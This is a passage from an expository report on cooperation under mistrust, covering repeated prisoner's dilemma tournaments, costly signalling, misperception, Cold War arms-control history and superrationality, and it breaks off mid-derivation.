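*The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes how Axelrod tested such strategies in 1979 by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that played them. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest entry and won.

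A program called JOSS shows why cleverer entries did badly. It played tit for tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other side cooperated. Against tit for tat, each unprovoked defection led the two programs to take turns defecting. When JOSS made another unprovoked defection during such an exchange, both programs defected on the same move and kept defecting for the rest of the match. Axelrod concluded that even expert strategists had been too competitive for their own good, too slow to forgive, and too pessimistic about how the other side would respond.

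Axelrod sent every entrant in his second tournament a full analysis of the first. Tit for tat won again, this time among 62 entries. Fourteen of the top 15 programs never defected first, while 14 of the bottom 15 sometimes did. Tit for tat never outscored its partner in a match. It won the tournament because nearly all its matches went well for both sides, while more aggressive programs won some matches by a wide margin but left both sides with poor scores in others.

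Tit for tat's victory in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on chance and on the other entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so it might have won the original tournament with different random numbers. Borufsen's program played much like tit for tat, but it could break out of alternating defections, and it switched to defecting when its partner looked random or hostile. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament with Axelrod's parameters.

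*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) covers 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments, some with errors and some with random endings. The strategies that did well overall tended to cooperate about as often as the average competitor in their tournament. A player surrounded by defectors should therefore not expect Axelrod's rules of thumb to apply unchanged.

A larger limitation for this subject is that the tournament matches were expected to be long. Axelrod told entrants in the second tournament that each match had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any move. That makes δ about 0.9965, far above the 1/2 that permanent retaliation requires or the 2/3 that tit for tat requires. The programs risked little by trusting each other, because being exploited once at the start loses very little compared with the gains from hundreds of rounds of cooperation. Trusting is riskier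 for most rivals who expect the worst of each other.

### Trust in a repeated game

The condition on the discount factor δ shows when a player would keep cooperating with a partner it knows will cooperate, so it does not cover a player who expects defection. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Game theorists have proved that if the players are patient enough, there are equilibria with any share of cooperative rounds between none and all.

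Suppose two self-interested players each choose once between permanent retaliation and always defecting. Their average payoffs per round, with later rounds discounted, are as follows.

| | The other retaliates permanently | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate permanently | R | (1 − δ)S + δP |
| Always defect | (1 − δ)T + δP | P |

When δ is above (T − R)/(T − P), the repeated game is an assurance game, even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma and both players are unsafe. Repetition removes the greed but leaves some of the fear, because a player who cooperates with someone who always defects still loses P − S in the first round.

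The belief threshold follows as before. If the other retaliates permanently, cooperating gains

A = δ(T − P) − (T − R),

and if the other always defects, cooperating loses

B = (1 − δ)(P − S).

Cooperating is the better bet when q, now the chance that the other has chosen permanent retaliation, is at least B/(A + B).

| δ | q needed, greed-led example | q needed, fear-led example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
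| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

In the fear-led example, δ = 0.6 comfortably meets the patience condition, but a player should start by cooperating only if it is at least 80% sure the other will reciprocate. With δ = 0.8, 40% is enough. The greed-led example needs the same minimum patience but a very different amount of trust, because fear is 1 there and 2 in the fear-led example, and the patience condition does not include S. Always defecting is risk-dominant until δ reaches 0.6 in the greed-led example and 0.75 in the fear-led one. At the δ of Axelrod's second tournament, a player needed only about a 0.2% chance of meeting a reciprocator to justify starting with cooperation.

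A longer future therefore makes up for a good deal of mistrust, though not for all of it. The table also suggests a practical remedy. Two rivals who divide one large exchange into many small ones put less at risk in the first round and more in the rounds that follow, which has much the same effect as raising δ. (The comparison leaves out players who would defect first and wait to see what the other does. Two of those will never begin.)

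### When goodwill weakens the threat

Overlapping goals reduce the temptation to defect, but they can also make retaliation harmful to the side that carries it out.

In the greed-led example, a safe power with α = 0.7 faces a self-interested rival. Counting its concern for the rival, the safe power values mutual cooperation at 5.1, being exploited at 3.5 and mutual defection at 1.7. If the rival defects, the safe power would rather go on being exploited than defect in return. Its threat of permanent retaliation is therefore not credible, and a rival who knows its payoffs will defect in every round.

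A limited retaliation can work. Suppose that after a betrayal both sides defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation, and that the two rounds start again if either side departs from the plan. If the safe power relents in the first round, it gains 3.5 − 1.7 = 1.8 at once. But the two rounds of mutual defection then start again, so cooperation resumes one round later. The safe power therefore loses 5.1 − 1.7 = 3.4 two rounds after relenting. It will carry out the retaliation if 3.4δ² ≥ 1.8, which requires a δ of at least about 0.73. The rival gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so a δ of 0.62 is enough to deter it.

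| Rounds of retaliation | δ needed to deter the self-interested rival | δ needed for the safe power to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible below 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | Never |

Longer retaliation deters the rival more but is harder for the safe power to carry out, and two rounds is the best compromise here. More goodwill makes retaliating harder. At α = 0.8, the safe power needs a discount factor (δ) of 0.78 to carry out the same two rounds.

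Goodwill can undermine the threat of permanent retaliation only in games where greed is larger than fear. In the greed-led example, if both players have the same α, goodwill helps at first. As α rises from 0 to the fear threshold of 1/4, the δ that permanent retaliation requires falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the players are playing chicken, so permanent mutual defection is no longer a credible threat at any δ. They would need a different punishment, such as one in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects, and the offender would have to accept that role. In the fear-led example, the fear threshold is 1, so the threat stays credible for every α below 1 and goodwill only helps.

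Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruistic family members are open to exploitation and may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals, which makes their agreements hard to enforce. Altruism also makes the breakdown of an agreement less harmful, because the two people still treat each other fairly well afterward. In one of their numerical examples, in which two people repeatedly share goods, the discount factor δ needed for cooperation rises as the two become more altruistic.

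Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, members of a group contribute effort to a common project and can then give up some of their own payoff to punish those who contributed too little. A member with reciprocity of strength λ and general altruism of strength a punishes anyone whose effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below (λ − a)/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 when a is 0, 0.3 when a is 0.2, and zero when a is 0.5. Over a middle range of altruism, people contribute just enough to escape punishment, so contributions fall as altruism rises. Above that range, people contribute out of concern for others, and contributions rise again.

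Hwang and Bowles's game has only one round, and its players punish out of anger, not to influence later behaviour. Experiments they cite support both parts of the mechanism. Subjects punished shirkers even when nobody would learn of the punishment until the experiment was over, and more altruistic American students spent less on punishing. The second effect was modest. One standard deviation more altruism went with 0.13 standard deviations less spending. A safe power that retaliates by calculation would not have this weakness, but the arithmetic in the table above would still apply to it.

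### Mistakes and forgiveness

Retaliation also causes harm when nobody meant to defect. If each player has a 1% chance of making the wrong move in any round, two players using permanent retaliation will cooperate for about 50 rounds on average and then never again. Tit for tat also does badly, because one slip starts a run of alternating defections, and a second slip can either end the run or turn it into mutual defection. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, which in both running examples averages 2.25 per round instead of 3. This holds however rare the mistakes are, if the game is long enough.

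The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and answers a defection with cooperation a fraction g of the time. In a long game between patient players, two limits apply to g. Someone who defects once gains T − R and expects to lose (1 − g)(R − S) in return, so g can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Someone who always defects gets T a fraction g of the time and P otherwise, and for that to be no better than R, g can be at most (R − P)/(T − P). The lower of the two limits is 1/3 in the greed-led example and 1/2 in the fear-led one. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same formula but puts the result for the greed-led payoffs at 25%, which does not follow from it.)

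Less patient partners should be forgiven less. In the greed-led example, the limit on forgiveness falls to 1/6 at δ = 0.8 and to zero at δ = 2/3.

Tournaments with errors only partly support this. In a tournament where 10% of moves went wrong, tit for tat came sixth of 21, behind a program that waited for two defections in a row before retaliating, but also behind two programs that estimated how responsive their partner was. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 tournaments with 5% errors. A strategy designed to allow for errors came first, and a version of tit for tat that defects forever after two consecutive defections also ranked high. Working out whether a defection was a mistake seems to matter at least as much as being forgiving.

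Mistrust makes this harder. Suppose a player thinks its rival is 80% likely to be a reciprocator who slips 5% of the time and 20% likely to be a constant defector. If the rival defects in the first round, the chance that it is a reciprocator drops to 0.04/0.24, or 17%. In the fear-led example with δ = 0.8, the player needs a chance of at least 40% to begin cooperating. If the same defection came after ten rounds of cooperation, the player would know it was a mistake, because a constant defector would never have cooperated.

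### A known last round

If both players know which round is the last, the threat of retaliation seems to vanish. No one can retaliate after the last round, so two self-interested players will defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It works even if the exact end is unknown, provided both players can name a date after which the future will be worth too little to deter defection.

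The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is self-interested and will reason in this way. Suppose instead that a player sees a chance p that the other is playing tit for tat and otherwise expects constant defection. The game lasts n rounds, and all rounds count equally. Against tit for tat, cooperating until the last round gains R − P in each of the first n − 1 rounds compared with always defecting. Against a constant defector, trying it costs P − S once. It is worthwhile when

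p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (n − 1)(R − P)].

| Rounds | p needed, greed-led example | p needed, fear-led example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2% |

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that a self-interested player has a reason to imitate tit for tat if its partner thinks there is a small chance it is committed to that strategy, since its first defection would reveal that it is not. There are then equilibria in which both players defect only near the end of the game, although neither is committed to tit for tat. Later work showed that doubts of this kind can support almost any level of cooperation, including very little, so the result shows only that cooperation is possible.

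In such an equilibrium, an unsafe partner cooperates until the last few rounds, so for most of the game a safe power cannot distinguish it from a safe partner by its record.

### Reputation among strangers

Players who will never meet the same partner again can still retaliate collectively if each can learn how a new partner has treated others. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) study a large population whose members meet at random. Before each meeting, a player sees a small random sample of the partner's past moves. The players are very patient, but a few of them follow fixed habits whatever the consequences.

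Those few are enough to break the schemes economists had previously proposed, and which outcomes are still stable depends on the relative size of greed and fear. When greed is larger, the only stable outcome is for all the ordinary players to defect. In the greed-led example, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator (greed) and 1 against a defector (fear), so a player gives up least by cooperating with someone who looks likely to defect. Players with bad records would then receive more cooperation than players with good ones, which would reward defection.

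When fear is larger, the incentive helps sustain cooperation. In the fear-led example, players who see at least two past moves can sustain cooperation with a simple rule: cooperate with a partner who shows no defections, defect on one who shows two or more, and sometimes defect on one who shows exactly one. This reverses the result for two players who keep meeting each other, where cooperation was harder to sustain in the fear-led example than in the other one.

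More information does not always help cooperation. If players can see what both sides did in each past meeting, cooperation survives only when a defector's gain is less than half of the cooperator's loss. This means the greed threshold must be below 1/2, so the greed-led population, at 2/3, still fails to cooperate. That population can cooperate if the record shows only how a player behaved towards cooperators, because a player can then punish a defector without damaging its own reputation. Heller and Mohlin show that such a record makes cooperation possible in every prisoner's dilemma they consider. The strongest form of the negative result assumes that players ignore the date and their own history. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible in the greed-led case.

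### Where retaliation cannot reach

Conditional cooperation depends on a betrayed player being able to notice the betrayal and punish it. A decisive first move can remove that ability. Let s be the chance that a defection disables the victim for good, so that the defector collects T in every later round. If the defection fails, the victim retaliates permanently. As δ approaches 1, an unsafe power is deterred only if R ≥ sT + (1 − s)P, so s can be at most 1/2 in both examples. A power that thinks its chance of success is better than even will defect however patient it is. With δ = 0.6 in the greed-led example, a chance of one in six is enough to tempt it.

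Secret defection weakens the threat more gradually. If each defection has a chance m of coming to light, and permanent retaliation starts only then, a player who defects in every round does no better than a cooperator when

m ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)].

In both examples, the minimum share of defections that a partner must expect to be discovered, if it is to cooperate, reduces to (1 − δ)/δ. This is a quarter for a partner with δ = 0.8 and two thirds for one with δ = 0.6. The calculation assumes that the victim never mistakes honest conduct for cheating. If it often does, retaliation becomes more frequent and deters less, because cooperators suffer it too.

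Cooperation can also break down when one side will soon have no retaliation to fear. Hofstadter imagines a buyer and a dealer who have exchanged goods honestly for years, until the buyer secretly learns that the dealer will die within a month or two. A self-interested buyer now has every reason to cheat. The years of honest dealing don't protect the dealer, because they depended on the prospect of future trade, which the buyer knows is gone. If the dealer knew what the buyer had learned, he would expect to be cheated and would do better to cheat first. Similarly, a rival that is growing stronger may cooperate only until it can ignore retaliation.

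## The case for reassurance and verification

Retaliation can deter an unsafe power, but a safe power that defected out of fear calls for a different response. The political scientist Robert Jervis, like Glaser and Kydd, argues that much of the defection rivals expect from each other would be motivated by fear. On this view, a player who expects defection should try to find out whether its rival is safe, and give the rival a way to find out the same about it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, attribute to Glaser and other optimists the argument that a state in real doubt about a rival's motives may take less risk by cooperating than by competing, since competing makes an enemy even of a rival that meant no harm.

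### Weapons that protect and weapons that threaten

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasts this with a householder, who can bar his windows without alarming anyone but burglars. He argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables.

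The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This affects how much a player loses by trusting a defector. In the fear-led example, the 67% threshold for a safe player with α = 0.5 assumes that the player values being exploited at 2. If strong defences raised that value to 2.75 and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to 33%. If a surprise attack would leave the player with 0, the threshold would rise to 86%. Jervis adds that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, so it has less need to guess.

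The second variable is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state differ from those that threaten others. Where they do, a safe power can buy only the protective kind, and its rival can learn something from its purchases. Jervis's best example is the missile-carrying submarine. Its missiles can destroy cities in retaliation, but they are of little use for finding and sinking other submarines, so two countries that rely on them can each build as many as they like without endangering the other's. A country that wanted to escape retaliation would have to invest in anti-submarine forces, and that would give it away. (The test is imperfect, because navies also want such forces to protect merchant ships.)

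| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Protective and threatening weapons look alike | Safe powers have to behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close, largely because of what its leaders believed. | Each side's arms still worry the other, but modest forces are enough. Jervis thinks most of history was like this. |
| They can be told apart | Safe powers can show what they are, but aggression can succeed, so each must watch the other closely. | Safe powers have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

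Beliefs about these variables can do as much harm as the facts. In 1914 the European powers believed that the war would be short and that whoever moved first would win, so each had reason to hurry. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into the enemy's territory.

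Britain and France learned that lesson and applied it to Germany between the wars. They kept a relaxed military posture, partly because they trusted in defence and partly because they feared provoking a conflict nobody wanted. Jervis observes that both sides could easily have felt secure behind their fortifications had Germany been content with its position. But Germany wanted more, and it spent its money on finding a way around them. A rival may still be dangerous even when favourable conditions make it less risky to treat it as safe.

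### A gesture that an unsafe power would not copy

Kydd studies how a safe power can prove that it is safe. He defines trust as the probability that the other side is safe. If every safe player cooperates, this probability equals q, and the trust threshold is q*. In the fear-led example, two players with α = 0.5 need a q of 2/3 to cooperate, so at q = 1/2 both would defect in a single round.

Now suppose they play two rounds with equal stakes. Unsafe players have α = 0. In the first round, safe players cooperate and unsafe players defect. In the second, a safe player cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the first. The table gives each player's total over the two rounds.

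| First move | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player | Average at q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe player cooperates | 4.5 + 4.5 | 2 + 3 | 7 |
| Safe player defects | 4 + 3 | 3 + 3 | 6.5 |
| Unsafe player cooperates | 3 + 4 | 0 + 2 | 4.5 |
| Unsafe player defects | 4 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 5 |

A safe player does better by cooperating in the first round, earning 7 rather than 6.5, even though it would defect if there were only one round. An unsafe player does better by defecting immediately, earning 5 rather than 4.5. It could pose as safe to exploit a trusting partner in the second round, but it would give up an immediate gain against a safe player and risk being exploited by another unsafe one. The first move therefore reveals each player's type, and two safe players cooperate in both rounds.

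A costly signal is an act that a safe player would take but an unsafe player would lose too much by imitating. Here the loss is mostly a risk, because a safe player who opens with cooperation loses nothing if the other player is also safe. The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

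If the first round has only a tenth of the stakes, the signal fails. An unsafe player who imitates gets 3.15 on average, compared with 2.3 for defecting at once, because it gives up almost nothing before the larger betrayal. But if every unsafe player imitates, the gesture leaves q at 1/2 and safe players defect in the second round, so unsafe players no longer gain by imitating. In Kydd's model, as Yoder and Haynes describe it, unsafe players in this range imitate only part of the time, and safe players respond to the gesture only part of the time. A cooperative opening can raise trust from q = 1/2 to the required 2/3 only if at most half of the unsafe players imitate.

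Offensive realists think this difficulty is general. When distrust is high, they argue, a meaningful gesture is too dangerous for a safe power to make, and any gesture it can afford is cheap enough to fake. The example shows how Kydd answers them. Let w be the stakes of the first round as a fraction of the second. By opening with cooperation, a safe player gains 0.5w now and 1.5 later if the other is safe, and loses w if it is not, so it should open this way when q(0.5w + 1.5) ≥ (1 − q)w. An unsafe player who imitates gains 2 later if the other is safe, but loses w now against a safe player and 2w against an unsafe one, so it should refrain when (2 − q)w ≥ 2q. For any q below 2/3, the signal therefore works when

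2q/(2 − q) ≤ w ≤ 3q/(2 − 3q).

| Chance that the other is safe (q) | First-round stakes that separate the types, as a share of the second round's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% to 300% |
| 30% | 35% to 82% |
| 10% | 11% to 18% |
| 1% | 1.0% to 1.5% |

The upper limit is always above the lower one, so some size of first round will work however little the players trust each other. More distrustful players have to start smaller. But the range narrows as trust falls, and players who then misjudge the stakes by a few percentage points will miss it. At 10% trust, nine openings in ten also end in a small betrayal. Mutual defection in both rounds remains an equilibrium throughout, but Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for players who could do better.

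Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students. They told each player the chance that their partner was safe (a third, a half or two thirds) and varied the first-round stakes from a fifth to twice those of the second. As the model predicted, safe players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and pairs of safe players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was smaller than Kydd would have hoped. When the chance of a safe partner was a third, 60–80% of safe pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. This happened even though the experimenters had tilted the payoffs in favour of cooperation and the players, unlike governments, knew the exact odds and saw every move correctly.

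### Misread moves

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, study what happens when players do not see every move correctly. They distinguish mistrust (doubt about what a rival wants), misperception (a mistaken view of what the rival did), and misunderstanding (doubt about what the rival believes it saw). In their model, the two sides take turns moving first. The second player responds to what it sees, but a cooperative move sometimes looks like a defection. Unsafe players always defect, and all players care only about the current round.

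Taking turns alone makes cooperation easier. In the fear-led example, a safe player with α = 0.5 needs to be 67% sure that the other is safe when both move at once, but only 40% sure when it moves first, because it can no longer hope to exploit a cooperator by defecting. If a tenth of cooperative moves look like defections, the 40% threshold rises to 44%.

Suppose both players are safe, each starts out 80% sure of the other, and the second player misreads the first cooperative move. The second player's confidence falls to 29%, so it defects, and it defects again when its turn comes to move first. If both sides can see that a misreading happened, the damage is temporary. The first player knows why its partner has turned hostile and keeps offering cooperation until its partner reads an offer correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two safe players in this position are certain to end up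 cooperating.

If misreadings are private, the same mistake can be permanent. The first player sees only a defection, which could mean that the other side is unsafe, that it misread the earlier move, or that it just cooperated and was itself misread. Given these possibilities, the first player's confidence falls to 43%, slightly below the 44% it needs to cooperate, so it defects too. From then on both types of player would behave the same way, so neither side learns anything more, and two players who wanted to cooperate defect forever.

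The third possibility arises when each side remembers only the other's latest move, like a new generation that inherits a feud without knowing how it began. After enough rounds, a safe player reasons that the two sides have had many chances to fall into conflict by accident, so the current conflict is weak evidence about the rival. The safe player offers cooperation again, and peace lasts until the next misreading. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars, separated by long periods of peace, between 1851 and the power-sharing agreement of 1957.

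With the same payoffs and 80% initial confidence, the cycles work out as follows.

| Cooperative moves misread | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds with a defection, both players safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 19% |
| 5% | 4 | 12% |
| 1% | 19 | 9% |

When misreadings are rarer, they start fewer conflicts, but each conflict lasts longer because an apparent defection is stronger evidence of hostility. In this example, the share of rounds with a defection never falls much below 9%, however good the information becomes. Kydd had concluded from a one-round model that tragic conflicts between safe powers should be a small share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold over a long history, and that conflict disappears only if initial mistrust falls as information improves.

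Unlike Kydd's safe players, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players never take a risk now to earn trust later, so their model probably overstates how hard the traps are to leave. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a far-sighted leader might end a trap with a gesture that is hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's mostly white rugby team at the 1995 World Cup.

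### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, when the American government regarded the Soviet Union as expansionist. Gorbachev gave up little when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and American officials dismissed the move as propaganda from a country that had just completed a series of them. He gave up much more later. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to destroy more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States, and to admit American inspectors. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Soviet forces left Afghanistan two months later, and in the autumn of 1989 the Soviet government let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

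These concessions fit the theory well. An invasion of Western Europe would have needed the tank divisions stationed in East Germany, so withdrawing them would have set back an expansionist power far more than one that wanted only to be left alone. The risk was also tolerable for Gorbachev. The Soviet nuclear arsenal was too large for any first strike to destroy, so even a hostile West could not have exploited the withdrawals very far. His domestic reforms, such as releasing dissidents and easing Jewish emigration, exposed the country to even less danger from abroad.

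American trust nevertheless grew slowly. Ronald Reagan said in Moscow in 1988 that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, began 1989 with a months-long policy review in which several advisers still suspected a trick. Like the students in the experiment, American leaders moved in the predicted direction, but by less than the theory would suggest.

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union retreated because it could no longer pay for its position. An untrustworthy power in financial trouble might have made many of the same concessions, so they may have been signs of weakness rather than goodwill. The two explanations are hard to separate because a weak economy also makes cooperation more attractive. The difference mattered less to the West than it might seem, because the withdrawals reduced the threat either way.

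### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that hid much of the largest biological weapons programme ever built. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

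Jervis's second variable is whether defensive preparations can be distinguished from offensive ones, and in biology this is difficult. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment and many of the same organisms as one that makes weapons, so honest conduct and cheating look alike from outside. The United States publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, but this was easy for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and closing known sites could not prove that there were no secret ones.

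There is evidence that some Soviet officials thought the renunciation was a fraud. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in a hidden American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. The American diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Soviet military intelligence false reports of secret work on biological weapons. If Garthoff is right, the United States helped create the kind of private misperception that Acemoglu and Wolitzky find so damaging.

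This does not make the Soviet Union a safe power acting out of fear. Officials who run a secret programme have a motive to believe that the other side has one too, and Alibek's belief is poor evidence of what the Politburo believed when it approved the work. A government that mainly feared American cheating also had good reason to demand mutual inspections, which Moscow had resisted for decades. The programme continued under Gorbachev, who received a memorandum about it from a Politburo colleague in May 1990. He was therefore breaking a treaty in his laboratories while sending costly signals with tanks and missiles, and those signals were a poor guide to what he was doing with another kind of weapon.

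### What inspection gives away

Inspection would have helped, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a power that may cheat and an inspector who sees every violation but also gets some false alarms. Suppose an unsafe power with the fear-led payoffs faces a safe inspector with α = 0.5, and honest conduct sets off an alarm 10% of the time. The unsafe power then cheats about 5% of the time, and the inspector retaliates after 59% of alarms. If the rate of false alarms doubles, cheating rises to 9% and retaliation to 71%. Cheating can't fall to zero, because every alarm would then be false, the inspector would ignore them all, and the unsafe power would gain by cheating again. A rule that made retaliation automatic would avoid this. With 10% false alarms, the unsafe power's average payoff would be 2.7 from honest conduct and only 2 from cheating.

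Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) identify a more basic limit in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also reveal where its forces are, how they work and how to defeat them. In the fear-led example with δ = 0.8, inspectors have to catch a quarter of secret cheating to deter it. If the security a state would lose from inspections that thorough outweighs the 1 per round it gains from mutual cooperation, it will refuse them, even if it is safe and has no intention of cheating. A refusal is then only weak evidence of bad intentions.

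Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in relations between the great powers before the Second World War, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had reason to worry that inspectors would spy on it. American officials said in 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on the United Nations inspection teams. The trade-off has also hampered attempts to strengthen the biological weapons treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, partly because it said the protocol would endanger national security and companies' commercial secrets. The missile treaty of 1987 was an easier case because it banned a whole class of weapons. A single banned missile would have proved a violation, and inspectors could check for them without learning where either side's submarines were.

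### When intentions change

Realists also object that a rival's intentions can change, even if its signal is perfectly convincing and inspectors find nothing. Jervis himself says that leaders who want peace cannot bind their successors, and that new opportunities or dangers may change their own minds. Suppose a costly signal proves that a rival is safe today, but each year there is a 10% chance that it turns unsafe for good. The chance that it is still safe is 73% after three years and 66% after four. A player with α = 0.5 needs 67% to cooperate, so by the fourth year it should go back to defecting unless it has had fresh evidence.

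A peaceful state can keep sending reassuring signals, as Gorbachev did almost every year, but each one shows only what the state wanted at the time. Inspections have the same limit. Inspectors can count weapons, but they cannot read the reasoning that will decide how a government uses them, whereas one computer program can read another's code. Concessions that reduce a state's ability to attack reassure others for longer than those that only express an intention. A Soviet leader who regretted the 1989 withdrawals could not have returned the tank divisions to Eastern Europe overnight, and neighbouring countries would have seen them coming.

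## The case for cooperating through similar or readable reasoning

The three views so far assume that, in a single round, a player can infer nothing about the other's choice from its own. A fourth view holds that some players can. If two players decide in the same way, or if each can see how the other decides, then each should expect the other to make the same choice it does. Cooperating could then be rational in one round of a true prisoner's dilemma, even between two unsafe powers.

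### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game he played by post with twenty friends in 1983. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting anyone, and that choice applied to their games with all nineteen others. The payoffs were those of the greed-led example, in dollars. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

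Hofstadter thought the rational answer was to cooperate. If reasoning can answer the question, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Rational players in the same position will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each of them prefers that all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and can rely on one another to do so.

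Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another did not want a magazine to name him as a defector. Two of the twenty picked at random would have made the same choice 56% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each person had decided independently with a 70% chance of defecting. The result therefore shows no sign of the link between choices that the argument requires. Hofstadter says that players who regard their decisions as independent should defect.

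Similar reasoning can also spread distrust. In a game invented by Hofstadter's friend Robert Wolf, each of twenty people can push a button for a guaranteed $100, or refrain and get $1,000 if nobody pushes. Nobody gains by exploiting the others, but a player who hesitates can infer that the others are probably hesitating too. Doubt can then spread as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's arms model. If the others decide independently, refraining has the higher expected payoff only when each of them is at least 89% likely to refrain.

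### An opponent with nothing in common

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the usual story about prisoners hides the problem, because most people feel some sympathy for the other prisoner and so don't prefer exploiting him to cooperating with him. In this report's terms, such people are safe powers, and they are not playing a prisoner's dilemma.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, replaces the second prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma with a paperclip maximizer, an artificial agent that values only the number of paperclips in its own universe. In his scenario, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that cures it can also be made into paperclips. The humans and the paperclip maximizer will meet only once.

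| | The maximizer cooperates | The maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Most readers would now defect on a cooperator without guilt, and the maximizer would do the same to them. Yet both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky ends by asking what the reader would do, without answering. His example shows that Hofstadter's argument, if it works at all, works even when the overlap weight is zero on both sides. The players have to decide alike, but they need not share any values. The example doesn't settle whether an agent with such different goals would in fact decide as humans do.

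### How alike the players must be

Let r be the probability that both players make the same choice, whichever choice that is. An evidential reasoner, who treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, expects rR + (1 − r)S from cooperating and rP + (1 − r)T from defecting. It should therefore cooperate when

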